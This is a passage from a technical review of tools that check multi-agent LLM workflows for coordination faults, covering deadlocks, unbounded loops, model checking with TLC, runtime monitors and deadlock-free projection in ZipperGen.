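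The path condition is a crude test of whether two steps can run at the same time, and it can err in both directions. If a router always picks just one of the two coders, neither can reach the other, so the rule reports a conflict that can't happen. If the reviewer can return work to either coder, as in the original coding team, a path runs from coder A through the reviewer to coder B, so the rule treats the coders as running one after the other and misses a real conflict. Both errors follow from Chen and colleagues' published definition, although they may not be common. In their tests, APSIS found 81% of the bugs in this category and wrongly flagged 6% of the repaired workflows.

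### How well does APSIS work?

For the main test, Chen and colleagues selected 135 bugs from six frameworks. They used only bugs that they could reproduce and that the frameworks' maintainers had fixed. Each faulty workflow came with its repaired version, so a perfect checker would flag the 135 faulty workflows and pass the 135 repaired ones.

APSIS reached 91% precision and 84% recall, or about 113 bugs found, 22 missed and 11 false alarms. The analysis typically took 0.7 seconds per workflow. With structural patterns alone, recall fell to 50%, because detecting 46 of the bugs required information about behaviour.

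Structural patterns found half of the bugs, although only a quarter of the larger collection was structural. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues credited each bug to whichever pattern fired, so a structural pattern could catch a bug they had classed as behavioural. The 135 test bugs may also have been a different mix from the 783. An extended version of CodeQL, a general tool for finding bugs in source code, also relied on structure but found only 17%.

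| Checker | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read the graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The frameworks' own validators caught none of the bugs, partly because the bugs came from issue trackers. When a validator rejects a workflow with a clear message, the developer usually corrects it and has no reason to file a bug report, so issue trackers mostly contain what the validators missed. Validators do miss many faults, but they may still catch others that are never reported.

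The language models found about as many bugs as APSIS did, but they also flagged roughly half to two-thirds of the repaired workflows. When Chen and colleagues required them to name the right category of bug, their recall dropped to between 39% and 44%. There is no equivalent figure for APSIS. The setup also put the models at a disadvantage. Each had to give six separate verdicts on a workflow, which created six chances for a false alarm, and it had only uncommented code and no tools. A coding agent that can run the workflow and check whether suspected bugs are real might do considerably better.

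Half of the test workflows contained a known bug, which is probably a higher share than a developer would see in practice. Precision depends heavily on that share. Suppose only one workflow in ten had a bug, and APSIS kept its recall of 84% and its false alarm rate of 8%. Among 1,000 workflows, it would find 84 of the 100 bugs and raise 72 false alarms, so its precision would be 54%. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a precision of 14%. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the repaired workflows closely resemble faulty ones and are probably harder to judge than ordinary correct code.

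APSIS also raised more false alarms in some categories than in others. In the misrouted dispatch category, it flagged 20% of the repaired workflows, possibly because it assumes that a router may choose any of its listed targets. It makes the worst-case assumption about any edge it can't determine before the run.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to bugs that Chen and colleagues hadn't seen. They derived the six categories from 31 of the reports, and they don't say whether they kept those 31 out of the test.

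### New bugs in real projects

Stronger evidence comes from a separate trial on more than 40 actively maintained open-source projects, in which APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three, so people outside the research team agreed the bugs were real. Five of the bugs were in NVIDIA's toolkit, and several were in official examples that developers copy into their own products.

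At least 16 of the 36 involved corrupted shared state. In one project, a step that should have waited for two parallel branches to finish ran once for each branch instead. In the coding team, the reviewer would start when coder A finishes and again when coder B does. Another project mixed up its records of paused runs, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. In a third, an agent refined the final answer after the review, and the refined version went out unreviewed.

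Some of the bugs were in loops that graph search alone would accept. One project had a limit on the number of steps, but the code that enforced it was unreachable. Another counted failures but reset the count each time, so it never reached its limit. In CopilotKit, a step repeated until the language model set a flag, with no other limit, which the maintainers confirmed was a bug. A wiring check can warn that only the reviewer's approval would stop the coding team's loop, though it can't predict whether the reviewer will ever approve a piece.

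LangChain warns developers not to give a node both a fixed edge and a router, because both can take effect. One of NVIDIA's examples had this fault, and its end was unreachable.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many false alarms they had to discard in these projects. They write that they "adapted" APSIS for the trial, and some of the bugs were in frameworks outside the six it normally supports, so a developer who installs the tool without adapting it may get different results. Several of the bugs, including one in which different customers shared the same storage, have little to do with coordination between agents. The maintainers thought the bugs worth fixing, but there is no record of how often the bugs had caused a failure.

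### What the platforms check themselves

Flandre and colleagues list what each of their ten platforms checks before deployment:

| Platform | Inputs and outputs | Behaviour of agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vellum | Interfaces | Test suite | None |
| Rivet | Data types | Test suite | None |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Descriptions of APIs | None | None |
| LangGraph | Data types | None | Compiling the graph |
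| CrewAI | Data types | None | Structure of the project |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Format of the data | None | None |
| Claude Agent SDK, Google ADK, DSPy, AutoGen | None | None | None |

Six of the ten check whether inputs and outputs fit together, but only two check anything about coordination. The two entries for behaviour are test suites, which have to run the workflow.

LangGraph's documentation mentions a search for orphaned nodes at compile time, but Gupta (2026), in *fix(langgraph): add compile-time detection of detached nodes*, describes unreachable nodes and dead ends in the Python version as "silently ignored" and proposes a warning. The JavaScript version does have an error for unreachable nodes, according to LangChain's *UNREACHABLE NODE*. LangChain's help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example of two nodes that lead only to each other, a mistake developers discover when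 a run hits the step limit. At the default of 10,007 steps, the run could make thousands of paid model calls before exposing a fault that a search of the two nodes would have found without any.

Any such search requires knowing where each step can lead. In LangGraph, a node can choose its successor while it runs, and Gupta notes that a compile-time check can't identify these destinations unless the developer declares them. In the coding team, the checker can examine every choice if the planner has to pick its next recipient from a declared list, but it would have no path to trace if the planner made up the name.

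### Checking a design before there is code

Agentproof and APSIS both require code to analyze. Flandre and colleagues propose an earlier check, made while someone is assembling the workflow on screen from ready-made blocks such as "assess", "plan" and "enforce". Each block specifies which messages it accepts, which information it needs and which stored data it may change. The software checks the assembled design against twelve rules and suggests a repair when the design breaks one.

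The rules fall into four groups:

- **Evidence:** an action that changes something must rest on evidence that an agent has already assessed. If there are several sources, the design must combine them first, so that the same event doesn't count twice.
- **Decisions:** a strong action, such as banning a user, must pass through one clear decision point. An action under a single authority must have only one source of control.
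- **Messages:** the receiver must accept the type of message it gets, and the message must refer to the right person. A penalty for the author of a post must not land on the user who reported it.
- **Appeals:** a person must be able to reach the appeal process even after a penalty, and a step that detects a need for review must lead to one.

In the coding team, the rule about a single source of control would flag a design in which the planner and the reviewer can both trigger a merge. The rule about appeals covers a less obvious fault. On Wikipedia, a user appeals by writing on a page, so a ban on writing to any page also blocks the appeal. A diagram could still show a path from the user to the appeal process, so someone would have to check how the ban changes the user's permissions to find the fault.

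To test the software, Flandre and colleagues produced 48 workflows from three designs for moderating online platforms. Half were correct, and the other half contained one to three planted errors. The software found every error and raised no false alarms. It also gave the expected results on 168 variants with changes such as having two agents share a task that one had previously done alone.

Each planted error violated one of the twelve rules, so the perfect score doesn't show that the rules cover the flaws of real workflows. As Flandre and colleagues explain, the test evaluates only whether the software applies its rules correctly. Nobody has yet run these rules on a collection of independently written designs, the way Chen and colleagues did with code.

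The graph also wouldn't show a review loop without an exit as a loop, though this is one of the faults that developers most need to find. The design format doesn't allow loops within a single pass through the workflow, so rejected work would have to return through stored data and start a new pass. None of the twelve rules limits the number of passes.

### The deadlock that the graph doesn't show

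None of these three tools would reliably find the deadlock between coder A and coder B. APSIS can recognise one kind of endless waiting, in which a step waits for inputs from several others but can never receive them all. But none of its patterns covers the order in which agents take locks. Agentproof's graph and the rules of Flandre and colleagues don't include locks.

The graph of the coding team is the same whether the coders take their locks in the same order or in opposite orders. In both versions the planner leads to the coders, the coders lead to the reviewer, and every node has a path to the end. To tell the safe version from the faulty one, a checker needs a description of each locking step a coder takes inside its node, and has to check every possible interleaving of those steps.

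## Can a model checker find deadlocks between agents, and do the repaired designs fail less often?

A model checker takes a description of this kind and works through every order of the steps. In a simplified form of PlusCal, a notation for concurrent programs that reads much like pseudocode, the two coders' faulty design looks like this:

```
CODER_A:
  acquire_lock(REPO); acquire_lock(TEST_SERVER);
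  finish_and_release_both();

CODER_B:
  acquire_lock(TEST_SERVER); acquire_lock(REPO);
  finish_and_release_both();
```

A state of this model records how far each coder has got and which locks it holds. The search starts with neither coder holding a lock and lists every possible next step. A coder can take only a free lock, so a request that has to wait doesn't count as a step.

| State | Coder A holds | Coder B holds | Possible next steps |
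|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | A takes the repository (state 2), or B takes the test server (state 3) |
| 2 | Repository | Nothing | A takes the test server (state 4), or B takes the test server (state 5) |
| 3 | Nothing | Test server | A takes the repository (state 5), or B takes the repository (state 6) |
| 4 | Both | Nothing | A finishes |
| 5 | Repository | Test server | None |
| 6 | Nothing | Both | B finishes |

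In state 5 neither coder has finished and neither can move, so the checker reports a deadlock. Its counterexample is the path from state 1 through state 2 to state 5, in which coder A takes the repository and then coder B takes the test server. The search checks every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, so it would have found a shorter path to a deadlock first.

The full model has 13 states, and in the other seven at least one coder has finished. Two of the four possible runs deadlock. The share of real runs that deadlock could be different, because the search ignores how likely each order is. If coder A usually starts much earlier than coder B, the deadlock might be very rare.

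Once the developer repairs the design by having both coders lock the repository first, state 5 can no longer arise. The search visits 12 states, and the only one without a next step is where both coders have finished. The same repair, taking locks in one fixed order, works for any number of agents and locks. In a circle of waiting agents, each one holds a lock and waits for a lock that the next one holds. With a fixed order, each lock in the circle would have to come later than the one before it, so the first lock would have to come later than itself, which is impossible.

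Language models can deadlock when they share resources. In *DPBench*, five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. The benchmark counts a run as jammed as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, although an agent could still put its fork down. When all five acted at once, GPT-5.2 jammed in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, while agents that moved at random jammed in 13%. One extra paragraph in the prompt, which told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 90% to zero in 20 runs. This suggests that a model will often follow a safe order if the design includes one.

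### A reviewer that stops too early

Deadlocks can also arise without any locks. Suppose the reviewer is instructed to handle two submissions, one from each coder, and then stop. It approves coder A's piece, rejects coder B's, and stops because it has handled two submissions. Coder B corrects its piece, resubmits it and waits forever for an answer. A test in which both pieces pass the first time wouldn't reveal the fault.

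Xia and colleagues found a larger version of this fault in a design for writing a survey paper. The design had four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor-in-chief, with six locks and 17 message channels. The analyst answered one request for figures from each researcher and then stopped. If the reviewer then asked a researcher for a revision, that researcher sent the analyst a second request, which nobody read. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The checker's counterexample was 97 steps long, and a person would have had little chance of tracing it by hand.

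The repair replaced the analyst's count with a record of which researchers had finished, so the analyst kept answering until they all had finished. The next search found the same kind of fault in the reviewer. After a second repair, the checker searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

### How TraceFix writes and repairs a design

Both repairs came from TraceFix, in which a language model writes the design and a model checker checks it for faults. Claude Opus 4.6 did all the design work in the published tests. It started from a task description that named the agents, tools, shared resources and channels, but left out the order of locks and messages.

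1. The model writes the topology as structured data. A simple program rejects it if, for example, a channel leads to an agent that doesn't exist.
2. The model writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, including every branch where an agent has a choice.
3. TraceFix translates the PlusCal into TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems as states and transitions, which Amazon Web Services has also used. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then searches the states.
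4. If TLC finds a violation, the model reads the counterexample and edits the agents' steps. The topology stays the same. The search then starts again.

TLC checks for four main kinds of violation: two agents holding the same lock, a deadlock, an agent that finishes while still holding a lock, and messages left unread after every agent has finished. It doesn't check for livelock.

Once a design passes, TraceFix copies each agent's PlusCal steps word for word into that agent's prompt. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow. In the coding team, the monitor would stop coder A from sending work directly to coder B, because no channel connects them, but it would not stop coder B from taking the two permitted locks in the wrong order.

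### What the checker found in 48 designs

Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks of their own, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. The scenarios included software development, drug research and chip manufacturing. Thirty designs (62.5%) passed at the first attempt. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs, and 11 of them needed only one. Fourteen of the 16 designs for easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with only four of the 16 for hard tasks.

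The 29 repair attempts had these causes:

| Cause | Repair attempts |
|---|---|
| Deadlock: an agent waits for one message when only another can arrive | 7 |
| Deadlock: an agent stops before the others have finished with it | 6 |
| Deadlock: other | 7 |
| The search ran out of time | 5 |
| Error in the PlusCal syntax | 3 |
| A message left unread at the end | 1 |

The most common fault occurs when an agent can receive either of two messages. In the coding team, the reviewer might choose to read from coder A next and get stuck, because coder A has already finished and only coder B's submission is waiting. The repair makes the reviewer check which message has arrived and choose a branch in a single step. Some of these seven cases may be mistakes in how the model used PlusCal rather than flaws in the plan, because an agent that reads whichever message comes first would not get stuck.

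Eight of the 29 attempts dealt with syntax errors or slow searches, so some of the 18 rejected first drafts may have contained no coordination fault. TraceFix's developers also supplied the tasks, and chose ones that need locks and messages. The 37.5% failure rate among first drafts is therefore a poor estimate of how many real designs have coordination faults.

All nine tasks that involved only locks passed at the first attempt, including one with seven agents competing for seven forks. Claude reliably applied the textbook rule of taking locks in alphabetical order. Xia and colleagues attribute every design failure to messages combined with retries, branches or long exchanges, but one of their own case studies is an exception. In a draft for parallel software development, a developer took the repository and then the build server, while an agent that ran the tests took them in the opposite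 order. This is the coders' deadlock, and the design's many message channels may have kept the model from applying the simple rule.

Whether a design passes the check also depends on how well the model described the task. If Claude had left the test server out of the coding team's topology, TLC would have found no deadlock over it.

### Four ways to run a verified design

A design can pass every check and still fail if the agents don't follow it. Xia and colleagues therefore ran all 48 tasks in simulated environments under four arrangements:

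- **Monitored:** agents follow prompts containing the verified steps, and the monitor rejects messages and lock requests outside the topology.
- **Prompt-only:** agents have the same tools and prompts based on the verified design, but no monitor checks the topology.
- **Mediated:** a central program handles all locks and messages for the agents, so they can't break the coordination rules.
- **Chat-only:** agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or verified steps.

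They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. In some runs they made one or two tool calls fail, for example by breaking a build. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
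|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediated | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediated agents got stuck least often but finished everything in fewer than half of their runs. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not change the plan, so the last few objectives often stayed unfinished. A monitored agent could try something else as long as it used permitted channels and locks. In the coding team, a mediated coder whose test server crashed might never submit its piece, while a monitored coder could restart the tests.

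The prompt-only result matters most for verification before deployment, because these agents got stuck in about a fifth of runs even though their designs had passed every check. Adding the monitor cut that rate by more than half, to 8.8%. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to agents that took permitted steps in the wrong order. Some of those runs may also have been livelocks, which the checker did not test for.

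With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated arrangements and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues conclude that the verified protocol protects performance when the model is weaker. But the prompt-only agents also had instructions from the verified protocol, and their completion fell about twice as much, so the protection seems to come from enforcing the rules during the run.

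The results from the chat-only agents are even weaker evidence about the effect of verification, because those agents lacked locks as well as a verified design. More than three in five of their tool calls tried to use a resource that another agent was using. Ordinary locks, without any model checking, would probably have prevented many of these conflicts.

### Verified and unverified versions of the same design

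The paired test comes closest to showing whether repaired designs fail less often. For each of 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues ran two versions of the design, one that had failed TLC's check and one that had passed, both with the monitor. They ran each version three times at each of three levels of injected faults, for 135 runs per version and 270 in total.

| Measure | Failed the check | Passed the check |
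|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | 31.1% (about 42) | 14.1% (about 19) |
| Average share of objectives met | 72.6% | 82.1% |

The repairs prevented slightly more than half of the stuck runs. If all 270 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand times. But the nine runs of each version share the same design and faults, so the evidence is closer to 15 comparisons than to 270 independent runs.

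The gap was smallest when all tools worked and largest when tool calls failed. This fits the faults the checker found, because an agent that stops too early causes harm only when another agent has to retry. The benefit in practice therefore depends on how often tools fail, and the test used an artificial failure rate.

These gains apply to designs known to be faulty. Only 18 of the 48 tasks had a draft that failed, so the 15 pairs presumably came from those 18. Xia and colleagues don't say this outright, but they label the versions as having passed or failed TLC and sort the tasks by whether the failure was a deadlock or a timeout. The tasks also look harder than average, since even the repaired designs got stuck in 14.1% of runs, compared with 8.8% for monitored runs across all 48 tasks.

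A developer who checks every design gains nothing in reliability when the first draft passes, because the design stays as it was. The average benefit over all 48 designs is therefore smaller:

- **Deadlock or livelock:** a reduction of 17.0 points in 18 of 48 designs averages 17.0 × 18/48 ≈ 6.4 points. If only the 15 tested designs improved, the average is 5.3.
- **Completion:** the same calculation turns a gain of 9.5 points into 3.6, or 3.0 if only the 15 improved.

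The average also obscures a large difference between easy and hard tasks. Two in 16 easy designs needed repair, compared with 12 in 16 hard ones. If each repair helped equally, the reduction in stuck runs would average about 2 points for the easy designs and about 13 points for the hard ones. Checking is therefore much more worthwhile for complicated designs than for simple ones.

Designing and verifying a protocol cost $4.33 and took about ten minutes per task on average. A run with GPT-5 mini cost about 19 cents. If stuck runs fell by 5 to 6 percentage points, it would take roughly 400 runs to recover the $4.33, counting only the money wasted on stuck runs. That comparison is too harsh on verification, because the $4.33 also covers writing the design, and a halted release or a ruined laboratory sample can cost far more than 19 cents.

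### A deadlock that never happened

The failed draft for the parallel-development task contained the coders' deadlock and a reviewer that stopped after three approvals, even if a developer later needed another review. The repaired version gave each lock to only one of the two roles and kept the reviewer working until every developer had finished.

| Version | Objectives met, no failed tool calls | One failed call | Two failed calls | Stuck runs |
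|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the check | 100% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 0 of 9 |
| Passed the check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 9 |

The deadlock that TLC found never occurred in nine runs of the faulty version. This supports model checking, because nine tests would have missed a real flaw. It also shows that a flaw in a design may rarely cause failures in practice. The faulty version did complete less work, but the lock order can't explain that because no run deadlocked. The reviewer that stopped too early is a more likely cause, although nine runs are too few to be sure.

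The repairs were less convincing where TLC had run out of time. To make the search finish, Claude sometimes lowered the limit on message queues or simplified how agents retry. In some cases the running system still used the full retry behaviour, so the agents could do things TLC had never examined. The results for these tasks were mixed, and one task showed no difference between the two versions. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such repairs can drift from the original task.

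Both models in the runs were small, and a stronger model might make the benefit of repair smaller or larger. It might detect that another agent has stopped responding and work around a faulty design. It might also follow a verified design more closely, which would reduce the failures that remain after repair. The paired test can't distinguish these possibilities.

Developers can sometimes avoid deadlocks without a checker. If each coder works on its own copy of the repository, as coding agents often do, only the test server needs a lock, and with one lock, two agents can't each hold a lock the other needs. Xia and colleagues recommend their method for resources that can't be copied, such as a laboratory instrument. Using a single agent also avoids deadlocks between agents. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a single agent cost about half as much per run as the team but took three times as long.

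### Faults that a deadlock search doesn't look for

A model checker reports only violations of the rules it is given. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a travel-booking team in which one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, but the first agent still books the flight for 14 June. A search for deadlocks misses this error because neither agent waits for the other.

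In the coding team, the planner could change a specification while coder A is still writing code for the old version. A checker can catch this if its rules forbid agents from acting on data that has changed since they read it. Khan used TLC to produce counterexamples for four faults of this general type, using models with two agents, at most two pieces of shared data and at most four operations. Small models can therefore expose a fault, even if they can't prove that a larger system is free of it.

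The booking example is invented, but Khan also reproduced a related bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently erased another. Preventing such faults by locking the data while an agent works used up to 2.3 times as many tokens. Letting agents work freely and checking for changes before they save used about 8% more tokens on one workload.

Other tools apply similar logic to agents but don't search a design in advance. *AgentVerify* (2026) is presented as a model checking framework and offers 23 rule templates, such as one requiring human approval before a high-risk tool call. Its best result, 86.67% accuracy on 15 artificial scenarios, came from examining records of completed runs. Such a check can't find violations that would have happened only if the agents' actions had interleaved differently. Simple conditions on individual actions reached 80%,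 which is one fewer scenario correct, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

*MCMAS*, by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, presents an older model checker that can express richer rules than freedom from deadlock. It is built for multi-agent systems in general, where an agent is any component with its own states and actions. It can check what agents know, such as whether coder A always knows, before merging its piece, that the reviewer has approved it. It can also check what a group can achieve, such as whether the two coders can ensure that the feature gets finished whatever the reviewer does. For a language model, "knows" would mean only that the information has reached the agent, because nothing guarantees that the model will use it.

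### How large a design can the search handle?

The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, a problem known as state explosion. In the simplest shared-code tasks from Xia and colleagues, three developers produce 525 states, five produce about 33,000 and seven about 2.1 million, so each additional developer multiplies the number of states by about eight. Searching the states for seven developers took 57 seconds. If the growth rate and search speed stayed the same, ten developers would take about eight hours and twelve about three weeks.

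All 48 final designs took less than 60 seconds to check, and half took less than one second. Two of the three slowest searches were for the two designs with the most states, although Xia and colleagues write that the time "does not track state-space size". Their tasks had at most seven agents. In a separate test with a 300-second limit, one manufacturing design timed out at every setting, including the default. The version that finished in under a minute presumably used a tighter limit on its queues or simpler retries.

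Model checkers can postpone state explosion. MCMAS represents large sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing each state. On its page *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, the research group behind MCMAS also offers experimental versions for systems with an unlimited number of agents and for systems that agents can join or leave. These versions would suit a planner that starts as many coders as a request needs, if someone can describe in advance how each new coder behaves.

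Message queues create a more fundamental limit. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) studies processes that each have a finite number of states and send messages through queues of unlimited length. In one example, a user sends a request at the same moment as a server sends an alarm. Each receives the other's message, but the user then waits for its request to be completed while the server waits for the alarm to be acknowledged. Both queues are empty, and neither process will send anything again.

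A program can easily find this deadlock because the example never has more than one message in each queue. With unlimited queues, no program can decide for every design whether a deadlock is possible, because a queue can then serve as unlimited memory. The processes can store any computer program's working memory in it, reading from the front and writing to the back. Deciding whether they ever deadlock would then require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

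The problem becomes solvable if every queue has a limit, or if there are two processes and only one of their queues is unlimited. With three or more processes, a single unlimited queue makes it unsolvable in general. The coding team has four agents, so no checker is guaranteed to work on every design of that size with an unlimited queue, although one might still work on many of them.

TraceFix deals with this by setting a limit, normally three messages per queue, and treating a fourth message as a violation. If TLC has searched every state and no queue ever held more than three messages, raising the limit would add no new states, so the design would still pass. As expected, four designs that passed with a limit of three also passed with limits of five and seven. However, TraceFix rejects some harmless designs, such as one in which the planner may send any number of progress notes before the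 reviewer reads them. The result also covers only the number of agents and the counter values in the model, so a pass for two coders doesn't prove anything about three.

Limiting the queues makes it possible to determine whether agents can deadlock, but the check can still be slow. *Exposure to Deadlock for Communicating Processes is Hard to Detect* (1983) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard for limited queues that keep messages in order, so every known method takes at least exponential time in the worst case. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* proposes avoiding the check by writing the design in a language that can't express a deadlock.

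## Can a design language make deadlock impossible?

In TraceFix, the model writes each agent's steps separately, and most of the deadlocks in its drafts arose because two agents' steps didn't fit together. The alternative is to write each exchange once, from the point of view of the whole team, and let software derive every agent's program from that text, a step computer scientists call projection.

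Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, illustrate it with the field's usual first example, the sale of a book:

| Joint description | Buyer's program | Seller's program |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sends a title to the seller | Send the title | Receive the title |
| The seller looks up the price and sends it | Receive the price | Look up and send the price |
| The buyer decides whether the price is within budget | Decide, and send the decision | Receive the decision |
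| If so, they exchange book and money | Receive the book, send the money | Send the book, receive the money |

Every send has a receive in the same row, so neither party can wait for a message that the other's program never sends. The buyer has to report its decision because the seller can't see the budget.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak built ZipperGen, a Python library that applies projection to language-model agents. They set out its theory in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart is a standard way to draw one run of a communication protocol. Each participant's steps appear in order down a vertical line, and arrows between the lines show messages. In a valid chart, every receive has a matching send, and no chain of steps and arrows leads back to where it started. A chart is complete if every message sent is also received.

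A ZipperGen workflow represents a set of charts, one for each course the run could take. The designer builds the workflow from messages, actions, choices and loops. For each action, the workflow specifies who performs it and the types of data that go in and come out, but not what happens inside it, so a model call and a person's approval look alike. Each choice or loop belongs to one participant, who alone evaluates its condition. In an example from ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents*, the line `if approved @ Editor` gives the choice to the editor.

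The projected program sends and receives the messages and calls the model only for its actions, so the model can't skip a message or address it to the wrong agent. TraceFix instead puts the verified steps in the agents' prompts, and the agents don't always follow them.

### A critique that arrives late

The main example in the ZipperGen paper has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator. In simplified form, the workflow is:

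```
PLANNER makes a plan
if the plan needs review (PLANNER decides):
    PLANNER sends the plan to REVIEWER
    REVIEWER writes a critique and sends it to ORCHESTRATOR
else:
    PLANNER records that there was no review
PLANNER sends the plan to EXECUTOR
EXECUTOR carries out the plan and sends the result to ORCHESTRATOR
ORCHESTRATOR writes a summary
```

Suppose that each agent simply reads whichever message arrives first. The following can then happen:

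1. The planner sends the plan to the reviewer and then, with its part in the review over, immediately to the executor.
2. The executor finishes before the reviewer has opened the plan.
3. The orchestrator finds the executor's result waiting and reads it.

Reading the result first is correct only if there is no review. If the orchestrator now writes its summary, the critique will arrive too late for anyone to read. The orchestrator can't go back and read the critique first, so the run can no longer end in a way the workflow allows.

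Insisting on one particular message isn't safe either, as several of TraceFix's drafts showed. The agent needs to know which messages to expect.

ZipperGen's projection supplies that information by adding control messages. The planner announces its choice to every other participant that appears in either branch, here the reviewer and the orchestrator. The orchestrator's program becomes:

```
ORCHESTRATOR:
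    receive the decision from PLANNER
    if there is a review: receive the critique from REVIEWER
    receive the result from EXECUTOR
    write a summary
```

Each pair of participants has its own queue, so an early result waits in the executor's queue until the orchestrator has read the critique. The reviewer gets a control message even if there is no review, which lets its program end instead of waiting for a plan. The executor gets no control message because it does the same thing with or without a review.

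In this workflow, the executor acts without waiting for the critique, and the critique affects only the summary. Bollig, Függer and Nowak intend this, but a developer who wants approval first would have to move the executor's message into a later step. Projection preserves the workflow's order even if that order makes a human review pointless.

### A loop whose length only one agent knows

Loops need control messages even if the agents have nothing else to tell each other. In another example from the paper, agent A keeps tossing a coin until it gets tails, and agent B has to do one step for each toss. Only A sees the coin, so without a message, no program for B could determine how many steps to take. The projected A sends B a signal to continue before each round and a signal to stop at the end, so three rounds take four control messages.

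In the coding team, the reviewer would own the loop:

```
CODER_B sends its piece to REVIEWER
REVIEWER assesses it
while the piece is not approved (REVIEWER decides):
    REVIEWER sends comments to CODER_B
    CODER_B revises the piece and sends it to REVIEWER
    REVIEWER assesses it
```

The earlier fault, in which the reviewer stopped after two submissions and left coder B waiting, can't occur here because each resubmission in the loop also puts a receive in the reviewer's program.

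Handling both coders is more awkward. If the designer writes one such loop for each coder in sequence, the reviewer has to approve coder A's piece before reading coder B's. ZipperGen's website shows a `parallel` statement for running two loops that share agents, but the language in the published proof doesn't include it.

### What the proof guarantees

The main theorem is that, apart from the control messages, the complete runs of the projected programs are exactly the runs that the workflow allows. Freedom from deadlock is a separate result. If D is the set of projected programs, it reads:

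∀M ∈ partial(D) ∃M′ ∈ complete(D): M ≤ M′

Here partial(D) contains the charts of runs up to any point, complete(D) contains the charts of finished runs, and M ≤ M′ means that M′ continues M. There is still a way for all the agents to finish, however far they have got. Since a complete chart has no unread messages, the result also rules out the leftover messages that TraceFix checks for separately.

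The proof is difficult because agents don't move from one part of a workflow to the next together. The executor may have finished its work before the reviewer has started. The central step, the Zipper lemma, shows that the earlier part can always finish in a way that fits whatever other agents have already done in the later part. Bollig, Függer and Nowak checked all their results with the proof assistant Lean 4. The proof covers only the mathematical language, so the Python library could still have bugs.

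Projection produces only sets of programs that can't deadlock, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary set can. Brand and Zafiropulo showed that this question is undecidable in general when queues have no length limit, as ZipperGen's don't in this theory. Projection also avoids state explosion. For n agents and a workflow of s statements, the projected programs together contain at most ns + 2(n − 1)s statements, or 200 for four agents and 20 statements.

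The guarantee holds only if senders and receivers agree on the types of data, which ZipperGen checks before a run, and each queue delivers messages in order. The theory covers only runs that end, so every loop has to stop eventually and every action has to return. The computer also has to give each agent a chance to run.

### Deadlocks inside the closed boxes

The condition that actions return is a serious limitation for the coding team. If each coder's work is a single action that takes both locks, the original deadlock can still happen. ZipperGen would accept the workflow because the locks are inside the actions, where it doesn't check.

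The designer can prevent this deadlock by making the workflow control access to the resources. For example, coder A could finish with the repository and test server and then message coder B to start. But coder B then has to wait even if coder A is slow and both resources are idle. A fixed lock order would avoid some of that waiting.

A model call that never returns also stops the run. Bollig, Függer and Nowak leave timeouts and their consequences to future work. Livelock also remains possible, because a reviewer that rejects every version violates the condition that loops end.

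Their medical example shows how a designer can limit a loop. Two models assess whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis, then exchange reasons until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the answer is "unknown". The limit works only if the action that counts the rounds adds one each time. Projection doesn't check that, or whether the diagnosis is right.

Agents can also act on outdated information. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a patch that passes its tests and then fails a later one, but another agent decides whether to merge it before learning of the failure. Bollig extends ZipperGen so that this decision can depend on the latest test status the agent has received and on whether that status is for the right version. This prevents merges based on tests of an older version,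 but an agent can still merge a patch before news of a failure reaches it. The extra checks add little overhead, less than 0.1 milliseconds per step and about 1.2 kilobytes per message in the code-review example.

### What other languages demand of the designer

ZipperGen draws on two older approaches, multiparty session types and choreographic programming. A session type describes which messages may pass over a connection and in what order. A multiparty session type does this for a group, and projection derives each participant's own type from it.

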